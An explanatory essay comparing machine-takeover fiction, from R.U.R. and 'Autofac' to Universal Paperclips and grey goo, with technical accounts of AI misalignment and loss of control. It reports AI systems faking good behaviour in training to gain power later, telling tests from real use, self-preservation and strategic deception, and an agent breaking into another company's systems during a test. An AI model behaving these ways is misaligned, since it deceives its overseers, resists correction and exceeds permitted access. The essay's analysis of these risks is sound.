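# Machine takeover in science fiction and in technical accounts of AI risk

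## What do "takeover" and "misaligned goal" mean?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, not people, hold decisive control over the world's future. Fiction writers have imagined it for more than a century. Technical interest came later. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might surpass human powers and take control, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces modern research on the problem to the early 2000s. The stories and the research use many of the same words but often describe different events, and they differ most in why the machine takes over.

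In *The Matrix* (1999), intelligent machines have beaten humanity in a war. One of their enforcers, a program called Agent Smith, tells a rebel he is interrogating that "Human beings are a disease, a cancer of this planet" (quoted in Ballor, *More Matrix Anthropology*). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, pointed to the actor's face in this scene. Smith has been blank and cool until then, but now he shows disgust with the same expression that people in every known culture show.

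In the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from AI risk research, somebody builds a very capable AI system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system neither likes nor dislikes people, but they use metal, energy and land that could go into paperclips, and they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. So it removes them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page opens with Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Paperclips suit the example because making them carries no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, so nobody can blame the result on a sinister assignment. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported a small real case in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models pursued a cybersecurity test so hard that it broke into another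 company's systems, and experts rejected the idea that it had turned malicious.

Yudkowsky argues that the Agent Smith picture comes to mind much more easily because humans evolved to predict other humans, and do it by imagining themselves in the other's place. The habit persists even when people know better. He cites a 1996 study in which Barrett and Keil told participants stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants still thought of Uncomp in strongly human terms, though less so than another group thought of God. The stories tested whether people imagine a mind as being in one place and doing one thing at a time, so they are only indirect evidence that people attribute hatred or ambition to machines.

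### Takeover and loss of control

A takeover can be sudden or gradual. If a family owns a company, a rival may buy most of the shares in a week, or the family may sell a few every year until outsiders hold the majority. Either way, the family can still give its opinion but no longer has the deciding vote.

The word "decisive" matters in the definition because people hand small decisions to machines all the time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It describes control as having levels, and a loss at a lower level need not spread upwards. An office that lets software book its meeting rooms gives up control of the rooms but not of the business. A takeover is a loss at the top level, where people together decide what future they want and can bring it about.

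Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This is close to takeover, but people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues write that AI systems could, without running anything themselves, disrupt human affairs so badly that people can no longer get what they need.

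The outcome can also come about in more than one way. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adopt an existing distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive case, people delegate important decisions to AI, out of trust or because their competitors are doing it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Researchers call the extreme form of this "gradual disempowerment". In the active case, AI systems work around or against human oversight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual account of the active case, in which systems whose goals do not match human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may disempower the people trying to control them.

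A dictator who conquers the world with obedient robots falls outside the definition because a person still makes the decisions, but this outcome is still dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats misalignment and misuse as a dilemma, because a powerful system that faithfully serves human goals would give the people in charge of it a degree of power that plausibly nobody can be trusted with.

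### Kinds of goal

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with another goal. For someone who plays the piano for pleasure, playing is a final goal and practising scales is an instrumental one, which they would drop if it stopped helping. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Nearly everyone in a modern society has reason to file one, even though nobody would say they have a drive to do it, because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of whatever else they want.

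His example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals can make the same instrumental goals useful, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. It also shows why we can infer little about motive from a bid for power, since one ruler may love ruling while another wants the throne only to get a canal built. Fiction has both kinds. According to AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, when an AI in a film tries to seize the world, it is usually as a means to something else. So the common criticism that films show machines wanting power for its own sake is partly unfair.

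Two more terms describe how much of something a system seeks. A maximiser always prefers more of what it values, like a collector for whom one more stamp always makes a better collection. A satisficer stops once a result is good enough. A shopper who buys the first kettle that works at a fair price is a satisficer, and so, in a very simple way, is a thermostat that cuts the heating at 20 degrees. The paperclip machine frightens people because it is a maximiser. Whether an order for only a thousand paperclips would be safer depends on what the system does to make sure it reaches that number.

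A misaligned goal is one that an AI system pursues but that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a call centre's managers want helpful service but pay staff by the number of calls they finish. The staff keep calls short, even though no one wishes the customers harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for the same problem in AI, where the target developers set is an imperfect stand-in for the one they had in mind. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely to be right.

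Misalignment is always relative to somebody's intentions, and "alignment" itself has at least three uses, which Jha and colleagues set apart:

- A system is aligned if it reliably does the task it is given. A chatbot that invents a court case fails here.
- A system is aligned if, in its social setting, it does not create or worsen harmful trends. A news feed that maximises clicks exactly as its designers asked, and polarises its readers, fails here.
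- A system is aligned if it does not steer the world towards undesirable outcomes. This is the sense that matters for takeover.

Failures of the first kind come from incompetence, while the takeover worry is about a system that competently pursues the wrong goals. Reducing a chatbot's errors therefore counts as progress under the first meaning, but Jha and colleagues note that people worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the system more capable without improving its aims.

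A misaligned goal is also far from enough for a takeover. According to Uuk and colleagues, alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary for it, since safety measures might restrain a misaligned system. A takeover requires a misaligned goal (or a great deal of careless delegation) as well as the ability and opportunity to act.

### Where a language model's goals come from

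In most films, somebody programs the machine's purpose into it. Today's leading AI systems do not work like that, and much of the technical worry starts from this fact.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world and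 can continue almost any text. It is not yet a good assistant, and may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Next, the developers train the model to follow instructions by showing it many examples of requests with good responses and adjusting the weights so that its own responses become similar. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which of several answers people preferred. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce the score by checking the answer or running the code. Finally, developers may surround the model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools. The resulting system, called an agent, can work through a long task with little help.

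Nobody writes down the model's final goal during training. The developers choose the texts, the example responses and the scoring rule, and they get back an enormous list of numbers that happens to produce high-scoring behaviour. An engineer can find the line in a thermostat's program that turns the heating off at 20 degrees, but a language model has no equivalent line that states its goal.

A user can type a goal into the system, such as "book a flight" or "fix this bug." The model receives that goal as more text to process, much as an employee hears a manager's instruction. Finding out whether the system then pursues that goal, or something near it, requires observing what it does.

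Watching what an agent does can give a false idea of its goal, as an experiment with a much simpler agent shows. Researchers trained it to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. The agent learned to get there and scored well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so nobody could have told from the training runs which one the agent had learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misgeneralisation. In the call centre example the target was badly chosen, but here the scoring was fine and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

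Inferring a goal from behaviour is even harder with language models. Their tasks are far more varied than a coin game, and the same report finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Some researchers look for signs of unwanted goals in the network's internal workings, but for now most claims about a model's goals are based on its behaviour.

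In this literature, a system has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about a certain result and keeps doing so when circumstances change. The coin agent had the goal of reaching the old spot only in this sense. None of this assumes that a language model feels anything.

### Five questions for comparing a story with a technical account

Asking five narrower questions about a film's portrayal of AI is more useful than asking whether it is "realistic", because a film can be badly wrong about robots but quite good on motives.

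1. What does the machine want? Agent Smith wants to be rid of a species that disgusts him, and the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips. Viewers can disagree about the answer even for a famous case: AISafety.info records a dispute over whether Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, is malicious or merely treats people as a threat to its goals.

2. How does it gain power? It may use weapons, or money, or persuasion, or break into other computers. Or it may do nothing at all, because people keep handing over the next decision.

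3. How visible is the process? Everyone notices a war. Nobody may notice a system that fakes good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises. Gradual delegation is a strange middle case, in which each step happens in plain view and hardly anyone adds the steps up.

4. What use does it have for people? A machine king needs subjects, and a paperclip maximiser needs no one. Chin and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis by Bales that helps here. AI systems might dominate people, which means actively exercising power over them. They might incapacitate people, by undermining their power to get the things they want. Or they might disenfranchise them, by playing the key role in settling humanity's future. Only domination requires a machine that takes any interest in ruling.

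5. What does the world look like at the end? It could be a battlefield, an orderly prison or a planet turned into paperclips. After a pure disenfranchisement it could even look much like the present, with people living comfortably and deciding nothing important.

A story might pair a plausible motive with an absurd method, and it would be a mistake to reject the motive because of the method.

Even a story that does well on all five shows only that a mechanism is coherent. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and he goes hungry because his food does too. The story is a quick way to explain goal misspecification, but the storyteller chose the outcome, so it is not evidence that a real system will fail in the same way. AISafety.info recommends treating such tales as illustrations, not arguments. Estimates of likelihood need other evidence, which is still thin. Uuk and colleagues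 reviewed 19 experimental studies of properties that could lead to an active loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the case "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps, mostly because results from artificial test conditions may not carry over to real use. The rating applies to the evidence and does not imply that the danger is small.

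## How do stories show factories that will not stop?

Storytellers described a machine that could produce anything and that its owner could not switch off long before there were factories. *Why the Sea Is Salty* (Ashliman, 2008) prints the Norwegian version of the tale alongside related versions from other countries. A poor man trades a side of bacon to the devils in hell for a quern, a small hand mill that grinds out food, ale or gold on command, and an old man in the yard teaches him how to handle it. His rich brother buys the quern without learning how to handle it, orders herrings and broth, and has to run from the flood. Later a ship's captain buys it to avoid long voyages for salt, but he leaves in such a hurry that he never asks how to stop it. The salt sinks his ship, and the quern is still grinding on the seabed.

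The captain wanted one shipload of salt but asked for salt without giving an amount, and the whole plot follows from that difference. There is little to say about the quern on the five questions. It has no aim beyond the last order. It overwhelms people in plain sight, by sheer volume, and has no use for them. It leaves the world much as it was, except that the sea is saltier.

In the Icelandic version, King Frodi's mill also grinds whatever he asks for, but two enslaved women, Fenja and Menja, have to turn it. He lets them rest only as long as a cuckoo stays silent, so they grind out an army against him. The sea king who kills Frodi takes the women and the mill aboard his ship and orders them to grind salt. When they ask at midnight whether he has enough, he tells them to carry on, and the ship sinks. Tales of the Enchanted Forest's *Why the Sea is Salt* (2023) traces the Norwegian tale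 back to the Old Norse poem about these women. The story therefore exists both as an accident with a mechanism and as a revolt by overworked labourers, and modern stories about endless production divide in much the same way.

In Robert Sheckley's "The Laxian Key" (1954), the runaway production starts by accident. The story is one of his comic tales about the AAA Ace Interplanetary Decontamination Service, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sheckley, Robert* entry describes as two hapless entrepreneurs whose schemes go wrong through strange technology and lack of forethought. According to the encyclopedia's *Grey Goo* entry, which calls the story an update of the salt-mill tale, an alien machine called the Meldgen Free Producer turns energy into an endless supply of Tangreese, a grey powder that the people of the planet Meldge eat. The machine can be turned off only with a Laxian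 Key, which does not come with it. Meldge already has a huge glut of Tangreese because others have unwisely switched on Free Producers before.

The answers to the five questions are almost the same as for the quern, except that the world ends up with a planetary surplus and a ruinous energy bill. Sheckley adds a product that nobody wants, whereas the quern made gold. His "free" machine with enormous running costs and a missing part is a joke for people who buy appliances, and it appeared in the middle of the American post-war consumer boom.

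### Butler's machines breed through people

In a German version of the tale that Ashliman prints, the captain hacks the mill to pieces with his sword, and every piece becomes a little mill that grinds salt. By the 1840s Manchester had something slightly similar, machines that made other machines. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote in his novel *Coningsby* (1844) that the sight filled the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". Taylor and Dorin (2020) quote him in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, and then describe how Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave such speculation a theoretical basis.

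Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. In June 1863 he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed that machines evolve because people build more of the ones they find useful, much as animals evolve because some variants leave more offspring. Machines therefore gain ground by serving people well, and they rely on people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. Butler predicted that machines would eventually hold supremacy, and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans.

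Butler expected servitude to machines to be comfortable. He reasoned that people generally treat their horses kindly, and that machines would depend on people too much to mistreat them, at least until the machines developed their own reproductive organs. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this was impossible, their servitude had already begun.

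Butler returned to the idea in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), titled "The Book of the Machines". Taylor and Dorin point out two changes. Butler now argued that no machine has to copy itself whole if machines as a group make one another's parts, and he compared this to flowers reproducing with the help of bees. He had also lost confidence that machines would treat people kindly. The machines of *Erewhon* live off people like parasites by exploiting the human preference for material gain, and market competition drives the process. People spend ever more labour and money on making machines breed better, while their own bodies may waste away as they have less to do.

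In Butler's account, neither people nor machines intend the takeover. His 1863 letter describes machine minds as perfectly calm and without wants. The machines gain power gradually and openly because people keep buying what is useful, and they still need people to breed and tend them. People end up like well-kept domestic animals in the 1863 version and in a sicklier state in the 1872 one. Of the works in this section, Butler's come closest to gradual disempowerment. It is unclear how seriously to take them, since commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him, and in an 1865 letter to the same newspaper he treated machines as extra limbs that had improved humanity. But the mechanism he describes does not depend on his tone. If people copy whatever helps them and come to rely on the copies, control can pass to the machines without any machine seeking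 it.

### R.U.R. and the revolt of the workers

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The robots are artificial people made of flesh, or something like it. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* page mentions the factory's kneading troughs and vats for the living material and its stamping mill for the bodies.

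In the English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), the general manager, Harry Domin, explains the business to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum wanted to manufacture a man to prove that God was unnecessary, and after ten years he had one that lived three days. His successor, young Rossum, was an engineer who saw that people do many things, such as playing the piano, that don't help with weaving or counting. He left those abilities out of his robots. Helena guesses that the best worker is the most honest and hard-working, but Domin tells her it is the cheapest. When the play opens, Domin is dictating letters about orders for 5,000 robots for New York and 15,000 for Hamburg.

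The factory in the play keeps running because customers keep ordering robots. Governments buy them as soldiers, and the orders continue even as people stop having children. Late in the play, with robots surrounding the building, the company's business manager remarks that demand, not management, controls output. Robots do most of the work, but the people in charge could halt production at any time, and each has a reason to continue.

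The killing has a separate cause. Helena believes the robots are oppressed and wants them to be more like people. To please her, the head of the physiological department secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, these robots can feel pain and irritation, come to despise their masters, and lead the rest in a worldwide uprising. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. They then find that they cannot make more robots without Rossum's formula, which is gone. Taylor and Dorin interpret the struggle over the formula as a struggle over the robots' DNA. In the epilogue, two of the humanised robots fall in love, and Alquist sees them as a new Adam and Eve.

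These machines want to be rid of their masters, and later to survive. They win an open war through greater numbers and with weapons that people gave them. They spare one man, first because he works and then because he might recover the formula, and no one else survives. The play is about industrial labour. A placard on the office wall advertises robots as cheap, and the rising is recognisably a workers' revolution, like the one in Russia three years earlier and the revolt of Fenja and Menja.

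The play's central premise weakens it as an account of AI risk. The robots are strong, clever, numerous and obedient until somebody changes the formula to give them feelings, which makes them dangerous. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine without feelings is safe, but the technical accounts of takeover contradict this.

### "Autofac", step by step

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" appeared in November 1955 in *Galaxy* magazine, which had published "The Laxian Key" a year earlier. In the text on Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* page, the characters reveal the background in conversation. Early in a world war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a planet-wide network of automatic factories to keep people supplied. The institute gave the network priority over the population for raw materials. The war then destroyed the knowledge of how to send the factories instructions. Five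 years after the network started, the war is over, but nobody can communicate this to the factories, and driverless trucks still arrive on schedule.

A man named O'Neill, who knows the system better than most, has come from another settlement to help two locals communicate with it. They smash a delivery, but the truck radios its factory and drops an identical load. They put the goods back on the truck, and it tips them off again. Then they pretend the milk is bad, drinking it, spitting it out and cursing. They get a complaint form with boxes for faults such as sour, rancid and bent. O'Neill realises that if they tick a box, the factory will test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore them. He has them write in the blank space that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The network cannot test for a meaningless word, so it has to send somebody to ask about it.

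The representative is an upright machine with the recorded voice of a technician who is probably dead. It says that it is purposeful but incapable of conceptual thought. O'Neill tells it that "pizzled" describes a product made when nobody needs it. The machine replies that people do need milk, that there are no cows, and that the network controls all the equipment for making a substitute. O'Neill then tells it outright to shut down. It answers with the story's central rule, that the network will begin to close only when its production merely duplicates production elsewhere. The network's sampling finds no production elsewhere, so it continues producing.

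The institute must have thought it sensible for the factories to withdraw only as civilian industry recovered, since people would starve if the factories withdrew earlier. But the network owns the machines and has already used up half a dozen basic minerals, so civilian industry has nothing to start with. The condition for stopping therefore cannot be met while the network runs. Doing without the network is no solution either. From a helicopter, O'Neill sees gaunt people beyond the factories' reach trying to rebuild a town with their bare hands.

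The settlers beat the representative to pieces. A repair team collects the parts, and an identical machine comes in and objects that wrecking equipment is against human interests, because raw materials are dangerously short and should go into consumer goods. The shortage leads O'Neill to suspect that neighbouring factories, which normally keep to their own territories and ignore each other, would fight over something scarce enough. The settlers pile up tungsten as bait for two factories that have run out of it, and the factories go to war, as Srinivasan (2001) recounts in *I’m Sterile—but My Robot’s Not*, a student essay that compares the story with the theory of self-reproducing machines.

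When the fighting seems to be over, the men search a ruined factory for machinery they can use. On a hidden level, they find the factory still working. It is shooting out metal seeds, each holding tiny parts that gather material and assemble a miniature factory. One of the humans remarks that if the seeds can leave the earth, there could be "autofac networks throughout the whole universe".

The network pursues, without malice, the goal its builders gave it, which is to keep people supplied. It has power because it owns the means of production and everybody has to eat. It conceals little and even encloses an inventory with each delivery, although nobody knew about the seeds. It treats people as customers and attends to their needs with some care, yet by the end it has stripped the planet and begun to spread.

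"Autofac" is closer to the technical accounts than *R.U.R.* is. Its factories are an example of goal misspecification. The institute wanted them to shut down once people could provide for themselves, but it measured this by outside production, which the factories themselves prevent. The network also defends itself for an instrumental reason. Damaged equipment produces fewer goods, so no one had to give the network a fear of death for it to protect itself. After O'Neill shorted out a factory's fence to steal data tapes, the factory built a better one.

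Dick explained it differently. Srinivasan quotes his later comment that fully automated factories "might begin to show the instinct for survival" found in living things. On that reading, the factories seek survival for its own sake, and the seeds are their offspring. The story allows this reading but doesn't require it, since sending factories elsewhere would also help a network with nothing left to mine fulfill its orders to produce. The autofacs also differ from present AI systems. Engineers put the autofacs' rules on tape, where another engineer could in principle have read and corrected them, and a language model has no such tape. The factories also don't deceive anybody about what they are for.

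Critics have found several 1950s worries in the story. Murphy (2018), in *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, sees the factories as mindless automation, so stupid that they go on producing after a war has destroyed most of the demand. This slightly overstates their stupidity, since the network samples demand constantly and its argument about the milk is correct. The flaw is in its stopping rule. The novelist Tom Disch called the story one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction, which fits the vanished minerals. Srinivasan reads it as a reply to the Cold War outlook of John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on both the atomic bomb and the theory of self-reproducing machines, and suggests that Dick may have read some of his papers. The dates don't settle this, since Dick's agent had the manuscript in October 1954 and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating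 Machines*, note that only a few specialists knew von Neumann's ideas on replication until a *Scientific American* article in 1955.

A 2017 television version changes the plot a good deal. In it, the war has killed everyone, and the factory has manufactured replicas of people so that it will have customers. Murphy strongly disliked the episode, but the twist does follow from the premise. A system ordered to serve consumers can follow its orders only if consumers exist, and those orders may not require the consumers to be human.

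### Universal Paperclips puts the player in charge

All these works show the machine from outside, but in *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player acts as the machine. Lantz based the game on Bostrom's paperclip argument. The screen shows little except numbers and buttons, and at first the player can only click a button that makes one paperclip.

In the first stage the player runs a business, selling clips and spending the money on wire, advertising and machines that make clips without any clicking. As output grows, the human owners grant the system more "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory. The player can also earn trust by curing cancer or bringing about world peace. These projects appear in the same list as improvements to the clip machines, and a player buys them for the same reason, to make more clips. Eventually the player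 has enough trust to release a fleet of hypnotic drones, after which the game has no customers or money and no further mention of the public.

In the second stage, the player turns the earth into clips. One kind of drone gathers matter, another turns it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips, while a counter shows how many grams of the planet remain. When it reaches zero, the player moves into space with probes that build copies of themselves. Some copies drift away from the original goal and become enemies, and the player has to fight a war against them. The last stage ends when the universe has run out of matter.

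In the game *Universal Paperclips*, the goal is to make paperclips. It is the simplest goal in any of these works, and the player adopts it without being asked why. The player gains power first through commerce and good deeds, then through mass hypnosis. In the early stages, the public can see everything except what the player will use its trust for. People are useful at first as buyers and as a source of permission, but they later become raw material, and by the end only paperclips remain.

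Lantz told *Wired* that an absorbing game gives people first-hand experience of being compelled by an arbitrary goal. His claim is about players and is little evidence of how an AI system would behave. But the game makes good use of the habit Yudkowsky described, because players who put themselves in the machine's place find that they bear humanity no ill will and are simply watching a number go up.

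Near the end, the defeated probes offer the player a new universe in which to start again. A player who refuses can finish turning this one into paperclips by taking apart the probes, the factories, and finally the processors and memory acquired throughout the game. This equipment was only ever a means of making paperclips, so its material can be used to make a few more.

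## How do stories show machine swarms, and could a swarm eat a planet?

The metal seeds in "Autofac" and the probes in *Universal Paperclips* are self-replicating machines, which build copies of themselves from the materials around them. A swarm of them is harder to stop than a factory because it has no single site to attack and one surviving machine can rebuild it. Writers have given swarms very different reasons to multiply, and in several of the best-known stories the machines need no intelligence.

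### Weapons that evolve

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a world war when the other side sends out "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that home in on the warmth of living bodies. Automatic factories deep underground make them. Technicians on the moon improve the designs at first, but then the claws begin to repair themselves, and the factories become too dangerous for people to approach. Troops on the side that built the claws are safe from them only while wearing a wrist tab whose radiation disables the claws.

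In *Second Variety*, the factories keep producing types of robot that no officer has seen before. One looks like a starved boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers who pity him lead him into their bunkers. By the end, the varieties have started making weapons to use on each other. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* calls the story the most explicit treatment of machine evolution in early science fiction, and quotes a character wondering whether the robots are "the race to come after man".

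Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island*, a Soviet story published in 1958, shows machines evolving step by step. Cookling, a military engineer, and his assistant, Bud, land on a barren island and spend three days leaving heaps of iron, copper and zinc around it. Cookling then unpacks a solar-powered metal crab, light enough to pick up, and says it will test Darwin's theory. The crab gathers metal and builds another crab, which does the same. Schlock Value's *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) recounts that Cookling hopes to release crabs in enemy territory, where they would cut up tanks and guns to make more crabs. When Bud asks how anyone would keep them off friendly territory, Cookling leaves that problem for later.

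The copies are slightly inexact. Once the metal runs out, Cookling sets the crabs against one another, expecting this to produce a better weapon than he could design. Small, quick crabs dominate for a day. They are lighter because they have no batteries, but this also means they stop moving at sunset, and heavier crabs eat them in the dark. Eventually a crab kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth, while the crabs ignore Bud, who has no metal in his.

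Cookling's mistake resembles goal misspecification. He wanted better weapons, but conditions on the island favoured any crab that could get metal, including the metal in his mouth. This can happen even if the crabs understand nothing, as long as they copy themselves, the copies differ a little, and there is too little metal for all of them.

### A standing order, and no order at all

In Fred Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963), the first berserker story, long-dead masters have set a vast fortress to destroy anything that lives, and it can pound a planet's surface into dust and steam in two days. EBSCO's *The Berserker Series by Fred Saberhagen* says that an alien race built the berserkers to exterminate a rival, and that the machines then turned on their makers. The series continued until 2005, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Saberhagen, Fred* entry describes the berserkers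 as enormous spaceships under AI control.

The berserkers come closest of these swarms to an agent with a final goal. Their final goal is a universe without life, and copying themselves is an instrumental goal, since more berserkers can destroy more life. Like a paperclip maximiser, they act without malice, and Saberhagen calls their campaign an "unconscious war against life". But a paperclip maximiser kills people as a side effect, whereas the berserkers' builders intended them to kill and defined the target too broadly.

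The swarm in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) also acts without orders. A human crew lands on the planet Regis III and finds clouds of tiny machines, descended from robots that an alien ship left there long ago. Each machine is almost harmless alone, but when disturbed they gather into a cloud and produce a magnetic field strong enough to wipe a person's memory. They are small and simple, need little energy, and have outlasted larger, cleverer machines. They have no plan for the planet and no interest in the visitors, who fail to defeat them even with far better weapons.

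In Wil McCarthy's *Bloom* (1998), the swarm consists of microscopic machines that turn whatever they touch into more of themselves. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the book opens with a single spore starting an outbreak in a city on Jupiter's moon Ganymede. The earth has already fallen, and cold is the only really effective defence. This weakness makes sense, because multiplying takes energy, and sunlight at Jupiter is about 27 times weaker than on the earth. By 2002 the idea was familiar enough for comedy, and a pink dessert topping threatens to replace all life in Jasper Fforde's *Lost in a Good Book*, published that year.

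Dneprov's crabs, Lem's clouds and McCarthy's spores could each ruin a world without anything deciding to do so, which would be a loss of control but not a takeover.

### Von Neumann's self-replicating machine

These swarms are possible only if a machine can copy itself. John von Neumann worked on this problem in the late 1940s. A machine that builds from plans would need plans of itself to make a copy. If those plans are part of the machine, they must include a plan of the plans, which must include a plan of that, and so on without end.

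Freitas and Merkle explain his solution, which has four parts:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine whose blueprint it receives.
- A copier, B, duplicates blueprints.
- A controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in turn.
- A blueprint, written f(A + B + C), describes the constructor, copier and controller, but not itself.

The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint. It then has the constructor build a new A, B and C from the blueprint and attach the duplicate. So (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) produces a second (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), which can do the same. This avoids the endless series of plans because the machine uses one blueprint in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a recipe without following it. Biologists later found that living cells also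 use their DNA in both ways, copying it and reading it to build proteins.

If the blueprint also describes some other machine, D, the replicator makes a D every time it copies itself, so it becomes a factory. Later copies also inherit changes to the blueprint, which allows evolution. In *From Idea to Reality* (2020), Taylor and Dorin stress that von Neumann wanted this because he hoped it would produce machines complex enough to solve hard practical problems.

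He had shown that self-copying is logically possible, but not how to build a swarm. As Taylor and Dorin point out, his design ignores fuel and energy and cannot repair damage. It also operates in a stockroom full of ready-made parts, whereas a machine in the wild would have to find and refine its own ore and supply its own power.

People often call self-replicating spacecraft "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever described one. They credit the first scientific proposal to Arbib in 1974, who asked in the same passage, "What if they start to mutate?" Freitas later worked out a detailed design, assuming roughly the industrial technology of the 1970s. Its starting factory would weigh 443 tons and take 53.7 years to double in size.

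### Grey goo and fifty doublings

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined replicators far too small to see. The book introduced the public to nanotechnology, by which he meant building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) quotes the book's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler called this the grey goo problem, though the replicators need be neither grey nor gooey. He chose the name to show that something could beat all other life at reproducing and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. Freitas and Merkle mention a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson as an early example of the same worry.

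The fear comes from how quickly repeated doubling increases a swarm's mass. Suppose a swarm weighs 1 kilogram and doubles at regular intervals. Ten doublings multiply its mass by about a thousand (1,024), so fifty doublings multiply it by about a thousand five times over, to roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is very close to Freitas's figure of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms for the carbon in all living things on earth. The swarm would reach that mass in 50 days if it doubled every day, or in 50 years if it doubled every year.

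Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. With daily doublings, the swarm weighs about 34,000 tonnes on day 25, roughly as much as a cargo ship. On day 40 it is still only a thousandth of its final size, and half of the final mass appears on the last day. Starting with a gram instead of a kilogram adds only ten days. The doubling time matters much more. Freitas's 443-ton factory would need 31 doublings to reach 10¹⁵ kilograms, which would take nearly 1,700 years at 53.7 years each.

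Freitas estimates that the smallest replicator able to digest living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. A swarm that started from one of these and met no obstacles would convert the whole biosphere in a little over two hours.

The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes. If that continued unchecked, the descendants of a single bacterium could outweigh all other life in about a day and a half, yet this hasn't happened in the billions of years bacteria have existed. Drexler described replicators in a bottle of chemicals that would outweigh the earth in under two days if they kept doubling, but he added that the chemicals would run out long before then.

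### What breaks the curve

A swarm that tried to eat the planet itself would run out of energy first. Natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of ordinary rock gives off less than a millionth of a watt, while Freitas estimates that useful nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Heat from the earth's interior is also far too weak. Living things are much better food because they contain both carbon and fuel. Even so, a swarm built of something like diamond might not get enough energy from them to use all their carbon, since diamond holds about ten times as much chemical energy as the same volume of wood.

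A swarm could run on sunlight, but once it covered the available surface, it could grow by only the same amount each day, because the sun supplies energy at a fixed rate. Freitas considered machines that are made from common elements in rock and spread over all the land on earth. They would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, and by then would have converted only the top centimetre of ground.

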